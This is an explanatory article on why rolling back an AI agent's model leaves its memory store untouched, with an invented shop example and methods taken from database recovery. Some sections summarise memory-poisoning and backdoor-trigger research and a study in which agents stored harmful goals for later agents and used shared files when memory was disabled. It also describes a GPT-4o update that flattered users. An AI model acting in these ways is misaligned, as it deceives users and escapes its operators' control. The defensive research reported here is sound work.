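# Reverting an AI agent's memory and written knowledge after a faulty deployment

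## What does an AI agent store, and why does it outlast a model rollback?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as those for looking up an order, sending an email or editing a file. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, because running it doesn't change its weights (the numbers that training produced) and each session begins with an empty context. Developers can let an agent carry information forward by giving it a memory store, which is any durable place that the agent writes to and later reads from, such as a file, user profile, shared note or database.

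Companies release agents in versions and sometimes withdraw one because it behaved wrongly. The standard response is a model rollback, in which operators restore the earlier model, prompt and tools. The rollback does not change the memory store, so the restored version reads the notes, profiles and summaries that the faulty version wrote.

Researchers have paid more attention to filling such stores than to repairing them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sorted 435 works on agents with persistent state and found more on accumulating and retrieving that state than on governing or recovering it. The paper calls its collection a scoped map and not a census, so this is only a rough indication of where research has concentrated. Product documentation has a similar imbalance.

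### Kinds of memory store

The simplest store is a directory of text files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes one for the company's hosted agents. It holds up to 2,000 documents of at most 100 kB each, which the agent opens and edits with the same tools it uses for any other file. One sample document contains a single line about using tabs instead of spaces. Other products store more structured entries. The profile records in AWS's *User preference memory strategy* are JSON objects (short structured text) with fields for context, preference and categories. Cloudflare sorts entries into facts, events, instructions and tasks. A newer instruction can supersede an older one, while events accumulate.

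The table gives the main kinds, with invented entries for the support agent of an online shop.

| Kind | What it holds | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Text file | The agent's working notes | "Ask for the order number before discussing a refund." |
| User profile | One person's preferences | context: late parcel; preference: replies by email; category: communication |
| Extracted fact | One statement from a conversation | "Customer 118 has a business account." |
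| Summary or episode | A short account of a session | "Parcel arrived damaged; agent sent a replacement; case closed." |
| Procedure or skill | Steps to use again | "Open the order, compare the delivery date with the refund period, then decide." |
| Knowledge base | Reference text for many sessions | "Customers may return goods within 30 days." |
| Vector database | Numbers that stand for a text's meaning | 0.12, −0.48, 0.07 and so on, linked to the fact about customer 118 |
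| Graph database | Relationships between people and things | Customer 118 → works for → Harlow Dental |

Several of these are derived from earlier entries. A vector database, for example, stores embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A sentence that a customer typed once may therefore be stored as a fact, an embedding, a link in a graph and part of a summary, and correcting the fact does not by itself correct the summary.

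Who shares a store matters as much as its format. AWS can keep a separate memory for each user, so a bad profile entry affects one customer. Anthropic lets many sessions attach the same store, with read and write access by default, and keeps their writes in sync. A wrong note about refunds in a shared store is then available to every session attached to it.

### How an entry gets in and comes back out

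Mem0, for example, is a memory service that sits between an application and its model. The application calls `add` to store memories after an interaction worth remembering, and `search` to retrieve them before the next request to the model.

A call to `add` sets off four steps. Mem0 first looks up related entries already in the store, to avoid saving duplicates. A language model then extracts whatever seems reusable from the new messages, turning "I prefer aisle seats" into "User prefers aisle seats", for example. Next, Mem0 removes redundant facts and computes an embedding for each one that remains. Finally, if the developer has configured it, Mem0 links the people, places and organisations that the entries mention. Mem0 keeps the text and its metadata in a conventional SQL database, which serves as the source of truth. It keeps the embeddings in a vector database and the relationships in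 a graph or entity store. Developers can skip the extraction and keep the raw messages, though Mem0 warns that mixing both methods can save the same fact twice.

New entries in this automatic path never overwrite old ones. If a user mentions moving from Austin to Seattle, the store can end up with both cities, and the application has to issue an explicit update or delete to remove the first. In an earlier design, described in Mem0's February 2025 documentation, a second language model decided whether to add each new piece of information, update an existing entry or delete one. After a faulty release, that design could have replaced a correct refund period with a wrong one, whereas the additive path keeps both entries, so someone can still find the correct one.

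Many systems also consolidate memory by merging and rewriting accumulated entries. AWS does this as each memory arrives, by deciding whether it belongs in a new record or an existing one. Anthropic's *Dreams* does it as a background job, in which a model reads a store together with 1 to 100 past session transcripts and produces a second store. In the second store, the model has merged duplicates and replaced stale or contradicted entries with the latest value. The original store stays unchanged, so an operator can discard the new one. But just after a bad release, the latest entries may be the ones the faulty version wrote. A consolidation job that always kept the latest value would then keep the error and drop the older, accurate entry.

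The model that writes the memory entries may be different from the model that talks to the customer. According to AWS's *Memory*, the default memory for AWS's hosted agents uses extraction and consolidation models that the service selects and AWS customers cannot choose. If the agent says something false in a conversation, the extraction model can store the falsehood even when it summarises the conversation correctly. Replacing the agent's model does not change the entries already saved.

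Retrieval puts stored entries back into the agent's prompt. Mem0 ranks entries by similarity of meaning, matching words and shared entities, and the application chooses which ones to include. AWS automatically searches each active category of long-term memory before the agent starts to reason and inserts the results into the conversation. By default, it retrieves up to ten results per category with a relevance score above 0.2. None of these default ranking signals depends on which version of the agent produced an entry. A developer can add a version filter if someone recorded the version when the entry was written.

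### What a rollback command restores

The model, the prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools and the accumulated memory determine how a deployed agent behaves. According to *The Rollback That Couldn't*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, prompts change daily, tool definitions weekly and memory with every conversation, and different teams often manage each.

Vendors mostly put the first three under version control. Anthropic's *Define your agent* lists an agent's contents as the model, the system prompt, the tools, connections to outside servers and packaged skills. It leaves out memory stores because an operator attaches those separately at the start of each session. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends versioning prompts, reasoning instructions, tool permissions and decision boundaries, and rehearsing a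 rollback that takes under five minutes. It does not list accumulated memory.

Restoring the earlier version is enough for an agent without memory. In *Managed Agents tutorial*, Nowicki (2026) built an agent that routes support tickets to one of four teams and tested it on twenty labelled tickets. The first version sent four of the five billing tickets to the right team. The second, which had a clumsy new rule about API usage, sent only two correctly. When Nowicki switched the sessions back to version 1, the score returned to four. Five tickets are a tiny sample, but the rollback was clean because the test sessions had no memory store attached, so the second version could not save anything for the first to read.

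Once an agent has a store, a version of the agent usually contains a pointer to it. DigitalOcean's rollback command, for example, redeploys an agent's earlier settings, and the control panel shows the old and new instructions, search rules and knowledge bases side by side. The command works only if the earlier version's knowledge bases, routes and guardrails still exist. DigitalOcean does not describe any step for restoring the text in those knowledge bases to what it was when the earlier version ran.

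Rolling back an AWS hosted agent restores its memory configuration, but not the records themselves. In AWS's *AgentCore harness versioning and endpoints*, each immutable version includes "memory" along with the model, prompt and tools, but this refers to settings such as which memory resource to use and how to search it. The records are stored in that resource, which several agents can share. If versions 1 and 2 use the same resource, pointing production traffic back at version 1 gives it every record left by version 2. If the operator had given each version its own memory resource, version 1 would return without version 2's records, but it would also lack anything customers had told version 2.

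Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, has a command that can undo some changes to stored state. According to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, a developer names a request to undo, and the framework restores the session's state and files to their condition before that request. Later prompts omit the undone requests, although the log retains them for auditing. The command does not restore state that belongs to the user or the whole application, or outside systems that the agent changed through a tool. A lesson from one conversation that was meant for use in others would be stored in that user or application state. Rewinding the session in which an agent learned a false refund rule would therefore clear the rule from that session but could leave it in the user's profile.

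What a rewind restores differs even between products with nearly the same name. ADK-TS's *Session Rewind* documents a separate TypeScript framework in which a rewind also restores user-level and application-level state. If other sessions have updated those shared values since the restore point, rewinding one session could erase legitimate changes. Operators therefore have to check which scopes a rollback command covers before relying on it.

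Some vendors provide separate operations for restoring memory. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a `RollbackMemory` call that returns a single memory to a previous revision. Anthropic has no dedicated restore command but keeps earlier versions of each document, which an operator can fetch and write back. Both methods work on one entry at a time and suit entries that were accurate before the faulty version altered them. An entry that the faulty version created has no accurate revision to restore, so someone has to delete or correct it. Whether a whole store can be restored to an earlier date depends on the snapshots or logs it keeps.

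### When an old prompt meets newer entries

Leaving the store alone can make the reinstated version behave worse than it did before the release. The blog post on tianpan.co sketches such a case. A team sees an agent inventing refund amounts and goes back to last week's prompt. That prompt refers to a tool called `lookup_order`, which another team has since renamed. The store is also full of preference summaries in the newer prompt's format, which the agent now mistakes for instructions from the user. The team is now running a combination of prompt, tools and memory that nobody has tested.

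The post offers an argument and a hypothetical incident, but no measurements of how often this happens. The mechanism is still plausible, given how retrieval works. Suppose a newer prompt tells the agent to begin a line with "R:" when a customer has asked for something once and the request needs no further action. The agent writes "R: skip the security question". After the rollback, the older prompt doesn't define "R:", so the model may treat the line as a standing order and skip the security question for that customer from then on. No component reports an error, because the database returned the requested record.

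The entry in this case was accurate throughout, but it became misleading when the agent reading it changed. A search for false statements would miss it, and deleting it would lose correct information, so the repair is to convert it to the older format. Preventing the problem takes less work where the product allows it. Anthropic lets operators attach up to 4,096 characters of instructions on how to use a store, separately from the agent's version. A description of the entry format placed there would still apply after the operator rolled back the system prompt, as long as they kept attaching the instructions to new sessions.

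### Versions A and B: an invented example

In this invented example, the round numbers are only there to make the different remedies easier to tell apart. An online shop runs version A of a support agent, and for ten days it also runs a new release, version B, on 20% of the traffic. Both versions read and write one shared store. Products support this kind of traffic split. For example, Google Cloud's *Manage revisions and traffic* explains how to divide traffic between revisions of an agent.

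Over the ten days the store gains 25,000 entries, 5,000 from B and 20,000 from A. The shop's refund period is 30 days, but 400 of the new entries turn out to list it as 60. B wrote 340 of these, and A wrote the other 60 after reading B's, so an error can pass from one version to another even when the second has no fault. The wrong entries make up 6.8% of B's output, 0.3% of A's and 1.6% of the total, so an employee who read 100 new entries at random would expect to find one or two.

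The shop withdraws B and sends all traffic to A. This completes the model rollback but removes none of the 400 entries. A still retrieves them when customers ask about refunds, and may write more.

A restore returns the whole store to an earlier recorded state, here the one from just before B's release. It removes all 400 wrong entries, along with the 24,600 others, most of which record ordinary things that customers said to the working version. It also undoes the changes that either version made to older entries during the ten days.

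Selective repair removes or rebuilds only the entries that the fault affected. The hard part is deciding which entries those are. Authorship is the easiest criterion to apply, but if the shop deletes everything B wrote, it loses 4,660 entries that do not contain the refund error and keeps the 60 affected entries that A wrote. To find those 60, the shop needs provenance, the record of who or what wrote an entry, when, and from which sources.

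| Action | Entries removed | Wrong entries left | Other entries lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rollback | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Restore to the day before B | 25,000 | 0 | 24,600 |
| Delete everything B wrote | 5,000 | 60 | 4,660 |
| Selective repair with complete provenance | 400 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is based on the shop deleting all 400. Some will also contain something worth keeping, such as a customer's address in the same sentence as the wrong refund period, and the shop will need to rewrite those instead.

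A smaller trial would have produced fewer wrong entries. AWS advises starting a new version on 5–10% of traffic. At 5%, with the same error rate, B would have written 1,250 entries, about 85 of them wrong. But A would still have read from the store that held them while handling the other 95% of conversations.

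## How do wrong entries affect the versions that read them later?

An error can pass through several steps before it reaches a new entry, such as one of the 60 that version A wrote in the invented shop. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a false preference changes an agent's claim about the user, then its plan for using tools, then its answer, and finally a new memory that it derives from the session.

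Some researchers study this spread by planting false entries, as an attacker would, while others let an agent accumulate its own mistakes. A bad release resembles the second case, because nobody worded B's entries to get past a filter. The attack experiments still show how long an entry can last and what triggers it, but their success rates don't apply to ordinary errors.

### Imitating a stored example

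Many agents keep records of finished tasks, look up the most similar ones when a new task arrives, and use them as worked examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how this practice affects three agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and the third agent classifies attacks on a network. Most runs used the model GPT-4o-mini.

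The team measured how closely each new task resembled the retrieved tasks and how closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. For EHRAgent, they compared outputs using a program that detects plagiarised code. The two similarities rose together, a pattern the team calls experience-following. When a new task looks like an old one, the agent tends to repeat what it did last time, whether or not the old output was right.

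Each agent began with 100 or 180 records, and the team compared four rules for adding more. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent got right.

| Rule for adding records | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Add what matches the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

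Saving everything made the driving agent perform eight points worse than saving nothing, while saving only good outputs made it perform ten points better. The last rule stands in for a careful human reviewer, and few live deployments could afford to have one check every conversation.

To test whether the stored mistakes were responsible, the team ran AgentDriver with the same retrieved records but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent did better immediately. Its lead over the ordinary version kept growing under the two looser rules, as the ordinary version's errors from earlier tasks fed into later ones. In a further test, the team added random noise to the starting records and let the agent save nothing new. Performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

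That last test is the closest to the situation after a model rollback, since the bad records were there from the start and the agent reading them was sound. It was harsher than the shop's case because the noise affected the starting records generally, whereas only 1.6% of the shop's new entries are wrong. But retrieval favors entries related to the question, so a customer who asks about a refund will bring up the refund entries, and wrong ones make up a much larger share of those.

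Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had repeatedly accompanied poor results. The network agent's accuracy rose from 63.33% to 67.67% when they judged results against known answers, but fell from 60.67% to 53.08% when a language model judged them, because the model sometimes discarded useful examples. A team that asked a model to pick out B's bad entries could also lose useful ones.

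### Writing the error into new entries

An agent that summarises its experience can recreate a mistake after someone deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Suppose B saves a rule that customers have 60 days to return goods. A reads the rule and grants a refund on day 45, and the store keeps the transcript. An employee then deletes the rule. The next time a consolidation job reads past transcripts, as Anthropic's Dreams does, it finds the refund and may infer the same rule again. B didn't write this new entry, and the entry doesn't contain B's text.

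The team tested whether keeping such rules does harm in three simulated environments, covering household tasks, online shopping and elementary science. In one comparison, the agent used past transcripts to write guidance for each task, and the researchers either discarded the guidance afterwards or saved it for later tasks. Discarding it raised success in all four settings, by amounts ranging from 3.3 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next on household tasks to 28 points for Llama-4-Scout on the same tasks. The agents wrote these rules themselves, with no attacker involved. Saving the rules made performance worse, but some may have been too general or irrelevant rather than wrong.

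The evidence that wrong entries lead to more wrong entries is weaker. The researchers flagged a stored rule when the success rate was at least five percentage points lower for tasks that retrieved it than for tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules that the agent derived from transcripts made under a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points. But the agent may retrieve particular rules for hard tasks, which also fail more often, and this would produce the same pattern. The paper presents the result only as an association and gives no group sizes for these rates.

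Consolidation can also carry forward material that an attacker has planted. *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a Russian news article, describes a demonstration by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Hidden instructions in outside content altered an Amazon Bedrock agent's summary of a session and carried over into later sessions through that summary.

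How often wrong content gets stored depends on the memory system. *MemoryDojo* (2026) planted entries in five systems and found that the planted content spread in all of them. Mem0 was the most resistant, storing it in 60.75% of attempts, possibly because its extraction step drops some detail. Wording designed to survive that step raised the figure to 77.42%. Extraction may offer less protection against B's error, since "customers have 60 days" is already the kind of short, reusable fact that the step is meant to extract.

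### Passing the error to other users

An entry that is correct for one user can be wrong for another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of a clinical database who asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. When a colleague asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent applies the saved definition and gives the wrong count.

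The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable in its original conversation, and paired each with up to three related tasks from other users. They kept only tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, completed correctly without the earlier conversation, and ran each pair three times. Two of the test sets were medical and used EHRAgent, the health records agent from the imitation experiments. The third used a simulated Slack workspace. With the earlier conversation in the shared store, the outcome changed in 59.6% and 70.7% of runs on the two medical sets and in 57.4% on Slack.

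These rates are high for a store that nobody attacked. But the researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and chose later tasks to match, so the rates apply to cases where an unsuitable entry is relevant to the request. The experiment did not address how often ordinary colleagues leave such entries for each other.

Most of the failures would have been hard to notice. On one of the medical datasets, 98% of them were confident wrong answers, and the agent returned nothing in the other 2%. On the other dataset, which has a more complicated structure, the altered code crashed or returned nothing more often, and wrong answers made up 59% of the failures.

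Yang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each interaction before it entered the store, removing personal conventions and keeping the rest. On Slack, where the store held only conversation, this cut the rate from 57% to 6%. The rate fell less on the medical datasets, from 60% to 41% on one and from 71% to 33% on the other. EHRAgent's records also include the program that answered each question, and the rewriting changed only the description, so a rounding rule removed from the description could still run in the program. The shop would face the same problem if B had saved a procedure that adds 60 days to the delivery date, because correcting every written note about refunds would not change the procedure.

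### Effects that appear only later

At the University of Calgary, Hadis Karimipour and a colleague examined 2,614 simulated sequences in which an attacker tampers with an agent's memory. The colleague describes the work in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. The pair followed each agent over a series of interactions and did not stop at whether the attack succeeded. They covered four kinds of attack:

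- chain poisoning;
- policy rewriting;
- backdoor triggering, where planted content stays inactive until a particular cue arrives;
- slow drift, where behaviour changes a little at a time.

The last two kinds of attack could get past tests that checked one step at a time, and their effects appeared only in later interactions. According to *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти*, which reports that the research appeared in IEEE Access, the simulations do not estimate how common such attacks are in practice.

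Much of the delay before a wrong entry has an effect comes from retrieval. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) planted false memories in agents and then gave them tasks either close to the attacker's goal or far from it. In tests that required actions, agents retrieved the false memory in 94–98% of the close tasks and 13–18% of the distant ones. Once they had retrieved it for a close task, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model, acted on it 60% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 did so 89% of the time. An entry can therefore sit unused through many ordinary conversations and then strongly affect the first relevant one.

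Testing an agent with single requests can miss the harm caused by entries saved earlier. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that leading models could do well against attacks within one interaction and still be vulnerable when an earlier request had planted the content. The later request that triggers the harm doesn't look suspicious. Saved skills were more vulnerable overall than session context or ordinary memories.

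All of these delays came from deliberate attacks, but an ordinary error can also have a delayed effect. If a customer returns a parcel on day 20, the agent should approve the refund under either a 30-day or a 60-day rule, so B's error makes no difference. It changes the decision only for requests between day 31 and day 60. A parcel delivered on the last day of B's trial doesn't enter that window until a month after the shop has withdrawn B. The restored agent would therefore pass a quick test with recent orders, even with all 400 wrong entries still in its memory store.

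### When a different version reads the entries

None of these experiments deployed a faulty release, withdrew it and then tested the earlier version on the store the faulty one left behind. The closest is a small test in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, where one model wrote the entries and another read them. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for tasks in simulated apps, one correct and one deliberately wrong. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted 30 tasks and succeeded on 23% without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the wrong ones.

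The drop from 23% to 20% is about one task, which could easily be chance. The difference between results with correct skills and with wrong ones is six tasks, so the main harm of a wrong entry may be that it takes the place of a correct one. The test used two unrelated models and errors created for the purpose, so it supports only the general point that a model can act on what another model wrote.

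*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more worrying form of transfer. Here too, researchers introduced the fault deliberately, using system prompts to give agents harmful goals. The agents could save those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory tool, some agents used shared files instead.

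Switching models may offer some protection when an entry contradicts something the new model already knows. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* tested 20 models with between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters and found that all of them could be contaminated. Whether the contamination lasted depended on its type, not on the model's size. False facts did not last when they conflicted with the model's training, but planted preferences and personas did. A shop's refund period is a fact, but version A is unlikely to have learned it in training, so it probably knows nothing that contradicts an entry giving 60 days.

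Two versions can easily end up writing to one store by accident, as in the invented example. tianpan.co's *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes trials that split traffic between two variants but separate memories by user, not by variant. One variant writes an entry, and the other retrieves it on the user's next turn. This also spoils the comparison, because if B's entries lead A into mistakes, A's error rate goes up and B looks less faulty than it is.

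### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic in ChatGPT, a product with user memory. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI published two post-mortems, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In the second, it wrote that user memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of memory increasing it broadly. This describes memory's effect on the faulty model while it was running. Neither post discusses whether that model left anything in users' memories that could influence the restored version, or mentions reverting any memories.

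The case therefore confirms that memory can make a bad release worse, but it is unclear whether this release had any effect after the rollback. If the update did save flattering conclusions about people, such as "User has a gift for picking investments," they would be harder to find than a wrong refund period. An employee can check "60 days" against the shop's policy but has no similar document for checking a claim about a user's talent.

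## How do database teams reverse a release that changed stored data?

Long before AI agents had memories, software teams had to withdraw releases that damaged stored data. A database keeps its contents separately from the programs that use it, so reinstalling an earlier version of a program doesn't undo changes to the data. The old program may fail to read the changed data, or read it normally and produce wrong results.

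Suppose the invented shop also has an ordinary order database, where the `refund_until` column holds the last day each order can be returned. Staff have moved some of these dates by hand as a favour to customers. A new release of the order software replaces the column with `refund_days`, a number of days, and sets it to 60 for every order instead of 30. The shop notices ten days later. Reinstalling the old software doesn't help, because it reads a column that no longer exists.

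### Down migrations

A migration is a script that changes a database's structure (its schema), its contents or both. Many teams write migrations in pairs, with an up script that makes the change and a down script that reverses it. The shop's down script would recreate `refund_until`, fill it by adding 30 days to each delivery date, and drop `refund_days`, after which the old software would run again. But the up script deleted the dates that staff had set by hand, and the down script cannot reconstruct them from the remaining data. Dropping `refund_days` would also delete whatever staff typed into it during the ten days.

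A down migration is safest when the release only added something and nobody has stored data in the addition yet. Engineers commonly advise against using one after the up script has deleted or merged data. It is also risky if the up script stopped halfway, because the down script may try to reverse steps that never happened. PostgreSQL reduces this risk by allowing most structural changes inside a transaction, a group of operations that the database completes or cancels together, but MySQL commits each structural change as it makes it.

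### Expand and contract

Teams can avoid needing a down migration by splitting a structural change across several releases:

1. Add `refund_days` and keep `refund_until` (the "expand" step).
2. Have the software write to both columns, and fill in the new one for existing orders.
3. Have the software read from the new column.
4. Drop the old column once the team no longer expects to need the earlier software (the "contract" step).

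Until the team drops the old column in the last step, it can reinstall the old software without touching the database, because the column that software needs is still there and up to date. This approach takes several releases instead of one, and the database has to store the same information twice for a while. A small application that can go offline for an hour may not need it.

The pattern keeps data readable but doesn't make it correct. If the software wrongly calculates a 60-day refund period and writes it to both columns, both are wrong. The same is true of agent memory. Writing each note in both the old and new formats would have prevented the earlier misunderstanding over "R:", but B's refund entries would still have been wrong.

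### Point-in-time recovery

Many databases keep a log of every change to their data. An operator with an older full copy can restore it and reapply the log up to a chosen moment, such as the minute before the bad release. This recovers the dates that staff set by hand, which the down migration could not. It also removes ten days of orders, payments and address changes. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) uses a similar case to argue for a better tool. An operator installs an upgrade that corrupts a mail server's data, and restoring the backup loses the data that arrived since the backup.

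PostgreSQL's version of this method restores every database on a server instance, so using it to repair one column would also take unrelated tables back ten days. Operators can limit the loss by restoring to a separate server and using that copy to replace only the damaged values in the live database. They must still decide which values to replace, since an employee may have agreed on a new return date with a customer after the backup. Restoring the live database itself makes most sense when the damage is widespread and the team catches it before much new data arrives.

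### Compensating changes and forward correction

A compensating change is a new transaction that counteracts an earlier one. If the software credited a customer £40 under the 60-day rule, the compensating change takes £40 back. Both entries stay in the accounts, so an auditor can follow what happened, and the shop keeps its other data.

Compensation rarely returns everything to its earlier condition. *The Data Rollback Problem*, another post by Pan on tianpan.co, imagines an agent that misreads a conversation and orders a $1,000 refund. Other agents pay the money, email the customer, file an accounting entry and update the revenue reports. The company can reverse the payment, but it can only follow the email with a correction. Pan advises teams to plan a correction for every action before deployment and to require human approval for actions that have none. He also advises making compensations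 safe to run twice. Otherwise a script that takes back £40 could take back £80 if someone reran it after a timeout.

With forward correction, the team keeps the new structure and releases fixed software along with a script that repairs the stored values. The shop's script might change every `refund_days` of 60 to 30. This approach keeps orders placed after the release, but the script also overwrites any 60 that an employee agreed with a customer. The wrong values stay in use until the team has written and tested the fix, so a shop that is paying out money in error should pause refunds first.

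These methods work better together. The shop could pause refunds, correct the column, recover the hand-set dates from a restored copy, and then decide whether to take back credits or honour what it told customers.

### Finding what a bad transaction affected

Compensation and correction both depend on knowing which records the fault affected. Researchers have studied this problem mainly as recovery from break-ins. An attack leaves a database in much the same condition as a bad release does, because the harmful changes are already permanent and legitimate users have made further changes that depend on them.

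In 2002, Ammann, Jajodia and Liu published a method for recovering from malicious transactions. It starts from a list of known bad transactions, then looks for legitimate ones that used their results, directly or through other transactions. Luenam and Liu built the approach into ODAM, a tool that repairs the damage in a commercial database while normal work continues.

A reads-from graph shows how such damage spreads. It has an arrow from one transaction to another when the second read a value that the first wrote. Here are five transactions in the order in which they ran:

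| Transaction | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing | New address for customer 118 |
| T2 (bad) | Nothing | Refund period of 60 days |
| T3 | Refund period | Approval of a refund for order 501, on day 45 |
| T4 | Address of customer 118 | Shipping label for parcel 902 |
| T5 | Approval for order 501 | Credit of £40 to the buyer |

The arrows run T1 → T4 and T2 → T3 → T5. The shop must undo T2, T3 and T5 but can keep T1 and T4. T5 never read the refund period, but it used an approval that depended on that period. A point-in-time restore to just before T2 would also have removed T4, and correcting only the refund period would have left the approval and the credit in place.

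The shop undoes the three transactions by restoring the last good version of each value they wrote, so the refund period returns to 30. If a legitimate transaction had since set the period to 28 without reading the faulty figure, the repair should keep the 28.

The graph can also include transactions that don't need repair. If the buyer had returned order 501 on day 20, when both rules allow a refund, the graph would still mark T3 and T5 as affected because T3 read the bad value. Rerunning T3 with the correct period would show that its result doesn't change, so the shop could leave both alone.

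### Replaying users' requests

Brown and Patterson built an undo system for a mail server around three steps, which they call rewind, repair and replay. The operator first restores all of the server's storage, including the operating system, to a snapshot from before the fault. The operator then makes any necessary repairs, and the system replays the requests that users sent since the snapshot.

The replay log contains requests, not their results. If faulty software put a message in the wrong folder, the log still has the instruction to deliver the message, and the repaired software can follow it correctly. Reapplying the faulty software's changes to the disk would bring the error back. A separate program logs each request before the mail software processes it, so a fault in the mail software doesn't damage the log.

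Replay can contradict what people have already seen. For example, a repaired spam filter might remove a message that someone read yesterday. The system compares the replayed output with a record of what the user originally saw, and usually puts an explanation in the mailbox if an important part has changed. It can also cancel a user's deletion of a message whose contents have changed, because the user might have kept the new version.

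Brown and Patterson tested the system with simulated traffic from 10,000 users over 30 minutes. Rewinding took just under ten minutes, mostly because of a workaround that let the operator undo the rewind as well. The replay then processed requests at 1.3 times their original peak arrival rate. The log needed about 0.45 GB per 1,000 users per day. These time and storage requirements seem manageable, but the experiment did not test whether human operators could use the method to repair a real fault.

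### Rerunning only what changed

Replaying every request takes time, and each rerun is another chance for something to turn out differently. Retro, a system for Linux computers, reruns only the programs that a fault could have influenced. Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), explain how it works:

1. During normal use, Retro records which programs read and write which files.
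2. After a break-in, the administrator identifies the attacker's first action.
3. Retro restores the files that this action changed and reruns the legitimate programs that had read them.
4. If a rerun produces something different, Retro repeats the process for the programs that used that output.

Retro doesn't rerun a program if the information it used is the same after the repair. A login program, for example, reads a password file that lists every user but depends on only one user's line. If the attacker changed a different line, Retro doesn't need to rerun the login.

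Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks: two by real intruders on a decoy server, two that the team designed to be difficult, and six from an earlier study. Retro repaired the damage in all ten. Six repairs needed no help, two required the administrator to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two required people to redo some work by hand. In one attack, where the intruder changed the administrator's password, Retro repaired only one process and four files because it skipped actions whose inputs had not changed. Without that check, it would have repaired 430 processes and 274 files.

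This precision requires detailed records. Retro slowed the tested workloads by 35–127% on a single processor core and produced 4–150 GB of logs a day. A website for submitting conference papers was at the low end of both ranges.

*Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) extended the idea to websites with a system called Warp. The administrator supplies a corrected program file, and Warp reruns past requests that used the old one. It replaces any result that differs from the original and reruns whatever depended on it. This suits a faulty release because nobody has to find the wrong records first, and a team often knows which version was bad before it knows which of that version's entries are wrong.

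The main test used MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, with 100 simulated users. It covered five kinds of attack and one mistake by an administrator, who gave a user too much access. Warp repaired all six:

| Fault | Page visits rerun | Original processing time (seconds) | Repair time (seconds) | Users with a conflict to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted by mistake | 13 of 1,000 | 177 | 11 | 1 |
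| Malicious script saved in a page | 14 of 1,007 | 179 | 17 | 0 |
| Malicious script sent through a request | 14 of 1,011 | 180 | 18 | 0 |
| Database commands inserted by an attacker | 22 of 1,005 | 178 | 30 | 0 |
| Requests forged by another site | 1,005 of 1,005 | 175 | 1,645 | 0 |
| Clicks captured by a disguised page | 1,011 of 1,011 | 174 | 1,752 | 3 |

For four of the repairs, Warp reran only 1–2% of page visits. The other two corrections affected every visit, so Warp reran the whole history, which took nine to ten times as long as the original processing. Chandra and colleagues attribute much of that delay to their unoptimised prototype. Correcting an agent's system prompt resembles these two cases, because every conversation uses the prompt. If B's prompt caused the refund error, applying a corrected prompt retroactively would mean rerunning all of B's conversations, including the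 many that never mentioned a refund.

Warp also repaired four ordinary software bugs in two other web applications, Drupal and Gallery2, without help from users. These bugs had damaged votes, comments, permissions and images, so they were closer to a bad release than the attacks were. An earlier system by Akkuş and Goel, which traced dependencies without rerunning anything, produced 82 to 119 false positives per bug. Excluding some database tables by hand reduced that to between zero and ten. The comparison supports rerunning as a way to avoid removing good data, although Warp's own developers did the testing, on bugs they already knew about.

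The site can stay online during a repair, but it handled 24–30% fewer page visits per second in the tests. Warp's recording also reduced the server's capacity by 24–27% when no repair was running, and used 2–3.2 GB of storage a day under constant load.

### Where agent memory differs

Like database teams, agent developers can log requests before faulty software processes them. The shop would keep customers' original messages separate from B's notes about them. Version A could then read B's ten days of conversations and write new notes. If the shop kept only B's notes, any customer detail that B recorded wrongly or left out might be lost permanently. Some data stores built for agents also keep snapshots or logs that allow a restore.

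Correcting the entries is harder because free text has no schema. A database query can list every order with a `refund_days` value of 60. B might have written "60 days", "two months" or "until the end of March", and a search for 60 would also find an entry about a customer who ordered 60 chairs. A one-line correction script can't handle all these cases, so someone has to read the entries or trust a model to do it.

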